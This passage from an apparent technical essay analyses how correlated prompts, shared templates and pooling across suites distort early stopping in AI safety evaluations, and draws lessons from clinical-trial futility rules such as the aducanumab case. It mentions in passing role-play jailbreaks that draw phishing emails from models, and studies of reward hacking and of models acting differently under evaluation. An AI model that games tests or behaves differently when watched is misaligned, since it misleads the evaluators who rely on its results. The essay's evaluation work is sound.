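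Evaluators can also learn more from a small suite. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured how likely each request was to produce a harmful answer, not just whether one answer was harmful. They then used the riskiest requests in a small set to forecast the highest risk in a much larger one. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their misuse settings, the method underestimated the worst request's risk about a third of the time. It also assumes that both sets come from the same source, so it helps forecast the risk from more requests of the same kind, but not from unfamiliar attacks.

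All of this supports spending the full budget, but not always on the planned tests. Pilditch argues that one of the main benefits of early stopping is that evaluators can redirect effort to rare events and to tasks at the edge of a model's abilities. A stopping rule does not ensure that they will, and a developer in a hurry to release a model may keep the savings instead. An evaluator can prevent this by deciding, before first looking at the results, where any unspent budget will go.

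## What correlated test items do to the prediction

The calculations so far treat the running example's 100 prompts as independent, but the prompts are variants of only ten templates. If the first 50 prompts cover only five templates, 50 harmless outputs may provide little more evidence than five failed attacks would. The predictive probability of 0.987, which triggers an early pass, is calculated as if all 50 results were independent.

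### Why items agree

The most obvious cause of correlation is a shared template. If a role-play about two con artists gets a model to write one phishing email, the same role-play will probably get it to write another. Topic matters too, because models resist some requests much more firmly than others. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested combinations of defenses against jailbreaks and found that the harmful behavior requested accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt got through. The attacker seems to matter less. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports a variance of 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between human red-teamers, both on a log-odds scale.

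Repeated samples of one prompt can agree almost perfectly. At temperature 0, a setting that makes a model pick its most probable words, reruns add almost no information. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, has 225 short scenarios and 6,750 runs per model. The paper reports that counting every run as a separate observation would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

Graders also make correlated errors. A model grader that mistakes a fictional framing for a harmless story will probably misgrade every variant with that framing, and repeating the grading helps very little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), model graders judged each answer ten times. On one benchmark, the ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

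### The design effect

The intraclass correlation (ρ) is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between templates. When each result is either harmful or harmless, ρ is also the correlation between the results of two variants of the same template. If the harm rate is h and one variant has produced a harmful output, the chance that another variant of the same template also produces one is h + ρ(1 − h). At h = 10% and ρ = 0.3, that chance is 37%. It would be 10% if the variants were independent and 100% if they always agreed.

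Correlation makes the total number of harmful outputs less reliable. Let v be the variance of a single result. The total for m independent variants has variance mv. A correlation of ρ between variants adds ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance becomes mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten variants per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 100 prompts have an effective sample size of about 53. At ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7 and the effective sample size is about 27. At ρ = 1, the effective sample size is 10.

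Writing more variants of the same template soon adds little. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), matching n₀ independent observations takes n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ) observations from a single correlated group, a number that grows without limit as n₀ approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, one template is therefore never worth more than 3.3 independent prompts, and ten variants are already worth 2.7. New templates help more. At the same correlation, 100 prompts made from 50 templates with two variants each would be worth 77 independent prompts.

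Real suites rarely have the same number of variants for every template. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* calls the average group size a reasonable approximation for m, but it can be badly wrong when one template has far more variants than the others. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, replaces the average with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. Suppose nine templates have five variants each and the tenth has 55. The average is ten, but Noonan's figure is 32.5. At ρ = 0.3, the design effect is about 10.5 instead of 3.7.

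### Measured correlations

Miller (2024) brought these corrections into language-model evaluation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The standard error usually measures how far a score might be from its true value, and the ordinary formula assumes independent questions. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which social scientists already used. For each ordered pair of different questions in the same group, the formula multiplies the two questions' differences from the average score. The sum of these products is divided by n², where n is the number of questions, and added to the ordinary squared standard error. The square root of the result is the clustered standard error. If answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

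Miller applied both formulas to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column below gives the correlation each ratio implies if the groups are the same size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| RACE-H (questions about a passage) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.1 |
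| MGSM (one math problem in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.3 |

The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered errors directly from evaluation results, using routines that its documentation describes as decades old. Newer studies have measured the correlation for other kinds of tests. *Who Gets Named* (2026) put 120 prompts to four models five times each and found a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, so its 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) is closer to a safety test, since it recorded whether models solved problems honestly or cheated, and it found a correlation of 0.26 within problems. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 for repeated runs of the same coding tasks, depending on the model.

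*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) generated 5,180 questions about industrial maintenance from only 118 expert rules. It reports a mean intraclass correlation of 0.896, one of the highest published figures, and concludes that the questions are equivalent to about 130 independent ones. But its confidence intervals became only 3.2 times wider when recalculated with the rule as the unit. That implies a design effect of about 10 and a correlation near 0.2, which would make the questions equivalent to about 500 independent ones. The 0.896 may be the reliability of each rule's average score, which would be about 0.9 for 44 questions with a correlation of 0.2. Even the smaller correction weakens the evidence for a difference between the two best models, raising the p-value from 0.15 when every question counted separately to 0.51 when every rule counted once.

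An evaluator can't assume that a published ρ applies to their test, because ρ depends on what the test counts. Noonan shows that for a pass-or-fail threshold, the relevant correlation is between the pass-or-fail results, which can differ greatly from the correlation between the underlying scores. In a collection of documents, the same 1,000 rows gave as much information as 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. In a simple model with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.6, the correlation between pass-or-fail results is 0.32 when the threshold is at the 90th percentile and 0.18 when it is at the 99th.

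This suggests that rare harms may have a lower ρ than common ones, and that the 69% on the log-odds scale from *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* is too high for a test in which harmful outputs are rare. This doesn't always hold. On a set of reading questions, Noonan found a correlation of almost zero between the scores of questions on the same paragraph, but 0.064 after a threshold turned the scores into yes-or-no results. It is safer to estimate ρ directly from the harmful-or-harmless results. Values between 0.1 and 0.3 are a reasonable starting range for templates, with much higher values for repeated samples of one prompt.

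Some safety researchers already correct for shared templates. The benchmark *SameFact* (2026) recalculated its confidence intervals by resampling 43 template families as whole groups, then left out each family in turn to see whether any one of them drove the results. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures how many components two jailbreaks share and discounts near-duplicates accordingly.

Developers often disclose too little for such corrections. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number that were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that failed at least once but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is what users would experience. Kaur wants developers to state the unit they counted,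 the number of responses per prompt, ρ and the effective sample size.

### Fifty clean prompts from five templates

Suppose the first 50 prompts in the running example are all ten variants of five templates, and none produces a harmful output. If all variants of a template give the same result, a template that works on the model adds ten harmful outputs, twice the number the verdict rule allows, so the model passes only if none of the ten templates works. With a uniform prior on the share of templates that work, the rule of succession gives the chance that none of the other five works as (5 + 1)/(10 + 1) = 6/11, or 0.545. An evaluator who assumed independence would have estimated the chance of passing at 0.987 and stopped.

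For intermediate correlations, a quick method is to divide every count by the design effect. At ρ = 0.3, the 50 clean prompts and the 50 remaining prompts each count as 13.5, and the limit of five harmful outputs becomes 1.35, which is rounded down to one. The beta-binomial formula then gives about 0.78. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in a binomial calculation is only a heuristic, and recommends modeling the correlation directly. One way is to draw a separate harm rate for each template from a beta distribution whose spread corresponds to ρ, which raises the result to about 0.85. The quick method is too pessimistic here partly because of the rounding.

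The next table uses the direct method. Its last two columns show how often a model with an average harm rate of 10% passes. In the first of these, the evaluator runs all 100 prompts. In the second, the evaluator also grants an early pass after 50 harmless outputs, the stopping point given by the independent calculation.

| ρ | Predictive probability after five clean templates | False-pass rate, full run | False-pass rate with the early pass |
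|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.987 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.947 | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 23.9% | 28.0% |
| 1 | 0.545 | 34.9% | 59.0% |

In the bottom row, each template has a one-in-ten chance of working and its variants always agree, so the full suite passes the model with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. The early pass requires only five clean templates, so its probability is 0.9⁵, or 0.590. Stopping early therefore adds 24 percentage points to the false-pass rate, compared with 0.2 for independent prompts.

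Even a correlation of 0.1 lowers the predictive probability to just under the 0.95 threshold, so an evaluator who allowed for it would keep testing. But at moderate correlations, most of the wrong passes would happen even without stopping early. At ρ = 0.3, running all 100 prompts passes the unsafe model 24% of the time because the suite has too few templates, and stopping early adds four percentage points.

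### Which prompts come first

The first 50 prompts could instead be five variants of each template. If variants always agree and all 50 outputs are harmless, the remaining 50 will be harmless too, so the predictive probability is 1 and stopping early can't change the verdict. The evaluator could even have stopped after ten prompts, one from each template. With weaker correlation, the predictive probability after 50 harmless outputs is 0.992 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.997 at ρ = 0.3, compared with 0.987 for independent prompts. Correlation therefore improves the forecast when the remaining prompts come from templates the evaluator has already tried, but makes it worse when they come from new ones.

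A random order works nearly as well. Suppose one template in the suite always produces harmful outputs and the other nine never do. If the evaluator runs whole templates one after another, in an order unrelated to their results, the first 50 prompts miss the bad template half the time. If the evaluator shuffles all 100 prompts, the first 50 miss all ten of the bad template's variants about once in 1,700 runs. Pilditch makes random order a condition for using optstop and requires items within a grouping to be exchangeable. AISI's Inspect software can shuffle the items but doesn't by default, so a suite stored template by template would run in the worst order.

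Ordering the prompts well corrects the forecast but adds no evidence. If variants of a template always agree, 100 harmless outputs from ten templates count as only ten independent observations. At the 5% level, they rule out only that more than 26% of such templates would work on the model, whereas 100 independent prompts would have ruled out anything above 3%. An evaluator who interleaves templates can therefore stop early, confident that the model would have passed the full suite, but still know little about attacks outside it. Stopping early is harmless only because the evaluator would have learned nothing from the other 50 prompts.

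### Predicting template by template

A hierarchical model like the one in optstop can handle test items in any order if it gives each template its own harm rate. To predict the rest of the evaluation, the evaluator draws an average and a spread for these rates from the posterior. If a template has been partly run, the evaluator simulates its remaining variants from its own results. If a template hasn't been run, the evaluator draws a new harm rate from the distribution with that average and spread, then simulates its variants. The evaluator then applies the verdict rule to the simulated total, repeats the process a few thousand times and counts the passes.

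The template-by-template prediction takes into account how the failures are spread across templates, as well as how many there are. Suppose five variants of every template have run and produced three harmful outputs in total. The independent calculation gives a 0.348 chance of passing regardless of which templates produced them. At ρ = 0.3, the template-by-template prediction is about 0.40 if all three came from one template and about 0.30 if they came from three different ones, because failures on three templates suggest a more widespread weakness.

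The evaluator has to supply ρ, and the results that would justify an early pass contain very little information about it. When all 50 outputs are harmless, every result equals the average, so Miller's clustered and ordinary standard errors are both zero. The variants may have agreed because they share templates or because the model refuses nearly everything. If anything, clean results favor a high correlation. Under the uniform prior, five clean templates are 8.5 times as probable at ρ = 1 as at ρ = 0, because perfect correlation reduces the 50 outputs to five independent draws. An evaluator who initially gave equal weight to correlations of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 would arrive at a predictive probability of about 0.69.

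The problem remains when a test produces only a few failures. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a pilot study with 20 items in which harmful answers were rare. The p-value for one effect on harmful answers was 0.025 by the standard calculation and 0.18 when the researchers resampled whole items. They attributed the higher value to a small share of resamples with almost no variation in harmful answers, and kept 0.025 as their main result. With so few items and so few harmful answers, neither p-value is very reliable.

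It is therefore sensible to repeat the prediction under several values of ρ and stop only if they all lead to the same decision. The most cautious value depends on the order of the tests. After five whole templates, high correlations give the lowest predictions. At ρ = 1, even nine clean templates give a prediction of only 10/11, or 0.909, so the evaluator could never pass the model before starting the tenth. When templates are interleaved, independence gives the lowest of these predictions. Interleaving therefore makes the decision much less sensitive to ρ, which nobody knows well, and this is the best practical argument for it.

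A hierarchical model also assumes that untested templates come from the same population as tested ones, but attack templates may differ too much for that to hold. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compares three versions of an automated attack on the open model Mistral-7B. The best version succeeded on 69% of the prompts, but at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. A model can withstand one template on a given request and fail with the next, so if an evaluator runs the most original attacks last, the prediction will be too optimistic, whatever value of ρ it uses.

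### Whole templates as the unit of an error guarantee

Anytime-valid tests have the same problem, but worse. The bet against a 10% harm rate passed a model after 34 harmless outputs in a row, which kept the false-pass rate at 5.0% for independent prompts. If variants always agree and the evaluator runs whole templates in order, 34 harmless outputs require only four clean templates. A model that produces harmful outputs on one template in ten would pass with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. The bet's odds were fair only for the first variant of each template. Once that variant has produced a harmless output, the remaining variants are almost certain to do the same, but the odds are still set for a 10% chance of harm.

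Shuffling the prompts lowers the false-pass rate in this example to about 35%, because the evaluator now sees nearly every template before stopping, but that is still well above the guaranteed limit of 5.8%. Wang (2026), in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, describes the same problem in a benchmark that tests whether models can read stock charts, where results from the same stretch of market history depend on one another. Wang notes that a sequential test remains valid if it bets on whole episodes or blocks, while random order only removes artifacts of the replay order. For a safety evaluation, this means placing one bet per template, on the share of its variants that produce harmful outputs.

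The guarantee then holds for every value of ρ, provided the templates themselves are independent draws, but passing requires many more templates. Even a gambler who stakes as much as possible on each template being clean gains only a factor of 1/0.9 each time. Ten clean templates multiply the fortune by 2.9, far below the 17.4 needed to pass, and it takes 28 to get there. No suite with ten templates can meet this standard, however many variants it has. If the evaluator can't rule out variants that always agree, ten templates are all the evidence there is, which is also why the full run's false-pass rate is 34.9%. A model with ten clean templates may still be perfectly safe, and a moderate ρ would make the evidence stronger.

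An evaluator can combine the two approaches by building the suite with as many templates as the guarantee requires, interleaving the templates, and using the hierarchical prediction only to fail models early. At worst, an error in ρ would then lead the evaluator to reject an acceptable model.

### Learning the correlation from earlier results

Questionnaire designers have found a way to predict the final result without estimating ρ. *Shortening the Current Opioid Misuse Measure via computer-based testing* (Finkelman, Kulich and colleagues, 2013) applies stochastic curtailment to a 17-item questionnaire that screens chronic pain patients for misuse of their medication. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, and a total of 9 or more is a positive result. The items clearly overlap, with separate ones on arguments, trouble controlling anger and getting angry with people.

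Finkelman and colleagues used the complete answers of 214 earlier patients. For each point in the questionnaire, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate the chance of a positive final result from the score so far. Any correlation between items was already present in these patients' answers, so the estimates reflected it automatically. The estimates produce a table of stopping scores. With a 95% threshold, for example, the questionnaire stops after ten items if the score is at most 3 or at least 8.

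They then applied the table to 201 other patients who had also answered every item. A fuller assessment, which included interviews and urine tests, determined which patients had signs of misuse. Sensitivity, in the last column, is the share of those patients whom the questionnaire flagged.

| When the questionnaire stops | Average number of items | Results that differ from the full version | Sensitivity |
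|---|---|---|---|
| After all 17 items | 17.0 | None | 0.703 |
| When the result is certain | 13.3 | None | 0.703 |
| At 99% probability | 10.7 | None | 0.703 |
| At 95% probability | 8.7 | 2 of 201 | 0.703 |
| At 90% probability | 7.0 | 4 of 201 | 0.688 |

The most aggressive rule cut the average length by 59%, while sensitivity fell from 0.703 to 0.688, a difference of one patient out of 64. This is good evidence that stopping on a predicted result can work with correlated items when there are enough earlier complete results. But the short version also keeps the full questionnaire's main weakness, and both miss about 30% of the patients with signs of misuse.

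Results from earlier AI models could serve the same purpose as the data from the 214 patients. Evaluators often keep item-by-item results for every model they have tested, and an unchanged suite gives each model the same prompts. They could look up how earlier models with a similar record at the halfway point had finished. The table would show whether many models had passed the first five templates and then failed the last five, and evaluators would not have to choose a distribution for the template harm rates.

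An early pass at 95% requires results from many earlier models to show that those with clean first halves nearly always pass. If 30 earlier models had clean first halves and all of them passed, the true chance of a later failure could still be as high as 9.5% at the 5% level. Ruling out a 5% chance would take 59 such models. Arviv and colleagues had stored results for 206 vision-language models, so public benchmarks can reach these numbers, but a private suite for dangerous capabilities may have only a handful. Models from one developer also share training data and safety methods, so they aren't independent, and 59 models might count as far fewer for the same reason that 100 variants do.

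Finkelman and colleagues also warn that their stopping tables are specific to the sample and that a different population of patients needs new pilot data. A new AI model is arguably always a different population. Unlike questionnaire respondents, it may have been trained on attacks that worked against its predecessors. That training would make the model look safer on old templates without changing how it responds to new ones.

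Evaluators could use earlier models only to estimate ρ, and estimate the new model's harm rate from its own results. This needs less data, because every earlier model with some failures helps show which prompts fail together. It is uncertain whether ρ carries over from one model to the next. In *DiagnosticIQ*, the reported correlation stayed between 0.872 and 0.914 across 30 models, which is encouraging, although it is unclear exactly what that figure measures. In the repeated coding runs, however, correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 depending on the model. An evaluator could take the highest value found among recent models as the cautious case for whole-template testing, and recalculate it whenever a new model completes the full suite. Some models would then have to run to the end even when a stopping rule would have let them stop early, because recalculating ρ requires complete results.

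## Closing several evaluation suites together

A developer may need a model to pass several suites before release, such as those on hacking, biological weapons and fraud. To close them all early, the evaluator needs the joint predictive probability, which is the chance that the model would end up passing every suite. It depends on the probability of passing each suite and the correlation between the suites.

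### When the model must pass every suite

Suppose a model must pass five suites, and each has a predictive probability of passing of 0.97. At a threshold of 0.95, each suite qualifies for an early pass. But if the suites are independent, the chance of passing all five is 0.97⁵, or 0.859. An evaluator who stopped here and declared an overall pass would have about a one-in-seven chance of contradicting the verdict from the completed suites.

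The model has a 3% chance of failing each of the five suites. If it would fail either all five or none, the probability that it passes all of them is 97%. If it could never fail more than one, the five risks add up to 15% and that probability drops to 85%. Any other pattern of failures gives a value between these two. Failures rarely exclude each other, though they might when one suite penalizes harmful answers and another penalizes needless refusals. They are more likely to coincide, because a jailbreak that works in one domain may work in others.

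The overlap has to be very large before it helps much. Suppose a shared weakness would make the model fail all five suites, and the remaining risks are independent. If the shared weakness accounts for two of the three percentage points of risk in each suite, the joint probability is 0.931. The weakness has to account for about 2.5 of the three points for the joint probability to reach 0.95.

An evaluator can avoid estimating the correlation by dividing the permitted risk among the suites. If each of the five suites has a predictive probability of at least 0.99, the joint probability is at least 0.95 whatever the correlation. Meeting this threshold can take only a few more outputs. In the running example with independent prompts, 50 harmless outputs give a probability of 0.987, which is too low, but 52 give 0.990.

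One suite that the model is very unlikely to pass is enough for an early fail, because the joint probability of passing can't exceed the lowest of the five. Several doubtful suites are harder to judge. Zhao, Zhang and Pong multiply the probabilities for separate drug trials in *Application of Resampling Method in Futility Analysis Based on Multiple Studies*, so two trials with a 50% chance each have a 25% chance of both succeeding. For five suites at 50%, this method gives a joint probability of about 3%, low enough for an early fail. If a strong shared cause affects all five results, the true figure could be as high as 50%. Multiplying is therefore close to the worst case for an early pass, but it can be much too pessimistic for an early fail.

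Requiring a model to pass every suite does not add false passes, but it does add false fails. A model that is dangerous only in biology still has to pass the biology suite, so it passes the whole program no more often than it would pass that suite alone. A model with a 2% harm rate passes the suite in the running example 98.4% of the time, but it passes five independent suites of that kind only 92% of the time.

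These calculations predict each suite's verdict from its own results. An evaluator could save more prompts by using one suite's results to help predict another's verdict. Full pooling treats the results as if they all came from one population, while partial pooling gives the other suite's results less weight. Drug developers have tried full pooling, and in one Alzheimer's program it led to a long dispute.

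### The aducanumab trials

In 2015, the drug company Biogen started two essentially identical trials of aducanumab, an antibody against the amyloid plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The trials, ENGAGE and EMERGE, enrolled 3,285 patients in total, who received a placebo, a low dose or a high dose. The main outcome was the change in a patient's impairment score after 78 weeks. The score is the sum of ratings in six areas, such as memory and personal care. Each rating runs from 0 to 3, so the worst possible score is 18.

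*Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (Gallo and Roychoudhury, 2023) describes the plan for stopping the two aducanumab trials early. When about half the patients had reached week 78, statisticians would calculate each trial's conditional power, assuming that the remaining patients in both trials would show the average effect seen across the two. A trial could stop for futility if its conditional power was below 20%.

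There was a good argument for this plan, since an average over two trials is more precise than an estimate from one. *Superiority of combining two independent trials in interim futility analysis* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also found that pooling led to better decisions even when the true effects differed somewhat. But in this case the interim results pointed in opposite directions.

| | ENGAGE | EMERGE |
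|---|---|---|
| Decline on the high dose compared with placebo, data to December 2018 | 15% more | 18% less |
| Conditional power using the pooled effect | 0% | 12% |
| Conditional power using each trial's own effect | 0% | 59% |
| Decline on the high dose compared with placebo, data to March 2019 | 2% more | 22% less |

The statisticians had calculated only the pooled values, and both were below 20%. The data monitoring committee recommended stopping, and Biogen ended both trials in March 2019. The company then analyzed the results that had arrived since December, and EMERGE met its primary endpoint with a p-value of 0.012. According to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*, scores worsened by an average of 1.35 points on the high dose and 1.74 on placebo. The FDA asked for conditional power based on each trial's own effect, which produced the 59%. In June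 2019, the FDA told Biogen that it would have been better not to declare futility.

EMERGE's success doesn't prove that the 12% was wrong, because events with a 12% probability happen about one time in eight. The trial also met its endpoint on about three-quarters of the planned information, not at its planned end. The contrast between the two trials, already visible in the December data, is better evidence against the prediction. The pooled effect was close to zero, which matched neither trial. Gallo and Roychoudhury point out that when conditional power at the observed effect is above 50%, a trial will almost always succeed if the trend continues.

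A change in dosing undermined the prediction further. The high dose was originally 6 mg per kilogram of body weight for carriers of a gene variant called ApoE4 and 10 mg for everyone else. In March 2017, Biogen raised it to 10 mg for the carriers too. If the drug worked, later patients would likely benefit more than earlier ones, but the calculation assumed a constant effect. In *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong*, Emerson (2022) argues that Biogen should have changed the futility rule at that point. Emerson would have dropped the analysis altogether.

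Emerson also found two versions of the rule in circulation. Under one, the program was futile if there was less than a 20% chance that *both* trials would succeed; under the other, only if *each* trial had less than a 20% chance. With the separately calculated values, the first version stops the program because ENGAGE had no realistic chance, while the second lets it continue because EMERGE was at 59%. According to Emerson, organizers of twin trials usually stop only when both meet the criterion. His own preferred rule would have required a conditional power below 1.5% in each trial to stop, so EMERGE would have continued even with the pooled value of 12%.

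### What the EMERGE result showed

Biogen said ENGAGE failed because fewer of its patients had received the increased dose. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports that, in an analysis done afterward, the ENGAGE patients who received the most aducanumab responded much like those in EMERGE. The FDA (2021) found that ENGAGE's high-dose group happened to include more patients whose disease progressed very quickly, which may also have contributed to the failure. The agency's clinical reviewer considered EMERGE exceptionally persuasive and recommended approval, as did its clinical pharmacologists.

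The FDA's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, disagreed and held that only the planned analyses were valid. These gave one positive trial and one negative trial. The apparent benefit in EMERGE might have come from faster decline in the placebo group after the dosing change. Emerson adds that the high dose did worse than the low dose in ENGAGE, which is hard to explain if patients needed more of the drug. Selecting the better of two trials also makes a false positive more likely, so Emerson puts the error rate for EMERGE at 0.02 or more.

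In November 2020, the FDA's outside advisers voted on whether EMERGE provided strong evidence without regard to ENGAGE. BioSpace (2020) reported that one voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The FDA nevertheless granted accelerated approval in June 2021 because the drug reduced amyloid plaques, which the agency considered a likely sign of clinical benefit. It required another trial to confirm that benefit. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it was abandoning both the drug and the trial. BrightFocus' *Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm to Be Discontinued* notes that the decision did not reflect concerns about safety or efficacy.

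Massie's objection is the stronger argument about what had been proved, because explanations found after the results are in can't overturn a negative result. But it doesn't show that stopping was right. The trials stopped because of the pooled prediction were the ones that could best have settled whether aducanumab worked. Stopping them delayed the proof if the drug worked, and if it didn't, finishing EMERGE might have prevented years of argument.

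### How pooling changes the risk of a wrong stop

Gallo and Roychoudhury calculated how often a trial of an effective drug would fall below the 20% threshold by chance. They assumed that the data were checked halfway through and that the trial had a 90% chance of detecting the hoped-for effect. The middle column below gives their results, and the right-hand column gives the same calculation for a drug with no effect.

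| How the trial is judged | Chance of reaching the futility threshold if the drug has the hoped-for effect | The same, if the drug has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 9.2% | 83% |
| Pooled with a trial that has the same true effect | 4.6% | 89% |
| Pooled with a trial of the opposite kind | 17% | 69% |

When the two trials are alike, pooling halves the risk of stopping a good trial and stops more of the bad ones. When they differ, pooling makes it more likely that a good trial is stopped and a bad one continues. If one trial has the full effect and the other has none, the pooled average is half the effect, so the forecast is too low for the good trial and too high for the bad one.

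In a safety evaluation, the 17% is the risk of wrongly failing an acceptable suite because another suite went badly. The fall from 83% to 69% is more serious for safety, because it means a good suite can keep a bad one from being recognized.

Partial pooling is a compromise between analyzing trials separately and pooling them fully. Deng and Roy, who had helped make the case for full pooling, later turned to a hierarchical model that lets twin trials share more information when their results agree more closely. *Bayesian hierarchical modeling in interim futility analysis for two parallel clinical trials* (Li, Roy and Deng, 2024) reports that this model performed better than either separate or fully pooled analysis, but that its behavior depends critically on the assumption about how much the true effects are likely to differ. Two trials provide very little information about that difference,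 and five suites only a little more, so how much the suites share depends largely on the evaluator's judgment.

### Sharing results across ten groups of patients

Cancer researchers face a version of this problem with more groups. In a basket trial, they give one drug to patients with different types of tumor that share a feature, such as a genetic mutation. Each tumor type is a "basket". In *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility*, Kaizer and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials with ten baskets of up to 25 patients each. The drug had a response rate of 30% in baskets where it worked and 10% in baskets where it didn't.

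They compared a standard two-stage design, which has one interim analysis after 16 patients, with designs that calculate the predictive probability after every patient from the fifth onward. One predictive design treated each basket separately. Another used a model that includes every possible grouping of the baskets and gives more weight to groupings that fit the data. The figures below are for predictive designs that stop a basket when its chance of success falls below 5%.

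Sharing helped when the drug worked in every basket or in none. Predictive monitoring with sharing had a power of 92.5% and a false-positive rate of 8.1% per basket, compared with 90% and 9.3% for the two-stage design. When the drug worked in no basket, the two-stage design needed an average of 20.3 patients per basket, predictive monitoring without sharing needed 14.8, and predictive monitoring with sharing needed 13.8. Most of the reduction therefore came from checking the results more often.

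Sharing information helped less when the baskets differed. With two effective baskets and eight ineffective ones, the two predictive designs performed about equally well at low thresholds. At a much more aggressive threshold of 50%, sharing lowered the power in the effective baskets from 49.5% to 44.2%. With five baskets of each kind, sharing raised the false-positive rate above the intended 10% at low thresholds. An alternative model that shared information more freely had a power of 98.5% when all the baskets were alike, but its false-positive rate was 16.5% when eight baskets were ineffective.

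Kaizer and colleagues conclude that sharing is worthwhile because its drawbacks were small in the scenarios they explored, but that conclusion may not extend to safety evaluations. None of those scenarios has nine effective baskets and one ineffective one, the closest match to a model that is dangerous in a single domain. Kaizer and colleagues also set the final standard for success by assuming that all the baskets were alike, and they note that a different assumption would have changed the results. Even without sharing, the chance of at least one false positive among ten ineffective baskets was far above 10%, because the designs limited errors only within each basket.

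### When a clean cyber suite should shorten a biology suite

Suppose an evaluator has two suites like the running example, one on cyber and one on biology, and all the prompts are independent. The cyber suite has finished with no harmful outputs in 100 prompts, and the biology suite has produced two in its first 50. Alone, the biology suite has a 0.671 predictive probability of ending in a pass, so it should continue. If the evaluator pools the suites, there are two harmful outputs in 150 prompts. The predictive probability rises to 0.965, and the model passes the biology suite early.

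Pooling shortens the biology suite if the model's harm rate in biology is low. At a rate of 2%, the suite would need an average of 54 prompts instead of 82. But at a rate of 10%, pooling more than doubles the chance of a false pass. The table shows how this risk grows with the number of clean, finished suites in the pool.

| Clean suites pooled with biology | Predictive probability after 2 harmful outputs in 50 | After 3 in 50 | Chance of passing biology at a 10% harm rate |
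|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.671 | 0.348 | 5.9% |
| One | 0.965 | 0.836 | 13.4% |
| Four | 0.999 | 0.985 | 25.7% |

With four clean suites, the model passes early even after three harmful outputs in 50 prompts, an observed rate of 6%, which is higher than the verdict rule would allow over the full suite. The pooled calculation attributes the three failures to chance because the rate across all the suites is only three in 450.

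Pooling is therefore most likely to miss a model that is safe in most domains and dangerous in one. Each additional clean suite makes an early pass easier to obtain, even though it may contain no information about the dangerous domain. Evaluators run several suites partly to catch such models.

Giving the cyber results less weight reduces the problem. If each cyber prompt counts as one-tenth of a biology prompt, the predictive probability after two harmful outputs is 0.75, and testing continues. The right weight depends on why the cyber suite was clean. If both suites put their requests into the same role-plays, and the model's only defense is its general training to refuse, clean cyber results are some evidence that the role-plays don't work on this model. An evaluator would have a better reason to use the cyber results if earlier models had usually done either well on both suites or badly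 on both.

Even then, the topic of a request can matter more than the attack, as it did in the study of layered safeguards. If the biology suite tests a separate safeguard, such as a filter trained to recognize questions about pathogens, the cyber suite provides no evidence about whether that filter works. The same is true if the suites measure what a model can do instead of what it refuses to do, because a model that can't write a working exploit may still know how to grow a virus.

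Sharing failures between suites is safer than sharing clean results. If a jailbreak works in the cyber suite, the evaluator has reason to try it in the biology suite and to withhold an early pass there until that test is done. Like an early fail, this can't add false passes. But the evaluator shouldn't fail the model on the biology suite because of evidence from the cyber suite, since that would repeat the mistake with EMERGE. Clean cyber results should shorten the biology suite only when good evidence shows that the two suites test the same weakness, and even then the biology results should nearly justify the early pass on their own.

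If the model is certain to fail one suite, the program's verdict is settled and the evaluator could close the rest. That saves money only if nobody will need the other results. After the ENGAGE trial failed, Biogen and the FDA argued over whether the EMERGE trial could support approval on its own. A developer whose model fails on biology may likewise ask to release it with biology questions blocked, and the decision would then depend on results from the suites the evaluator had closed.

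## Whether later tests resemble earlier ones

The predictions in the running example assume that the prompts already run are a fair guide to those still to come. Biogen's forecast for aducanumab similarly assumed that the drug's effect was constant, despite the change in dosing. *Bayesian Efficacy Monitoring Via Predictive Probability*, a clinical trial calculator by Lee, Kuo and colleagues, also makes this assumption, because its formula uses one response rate for both current and future data.

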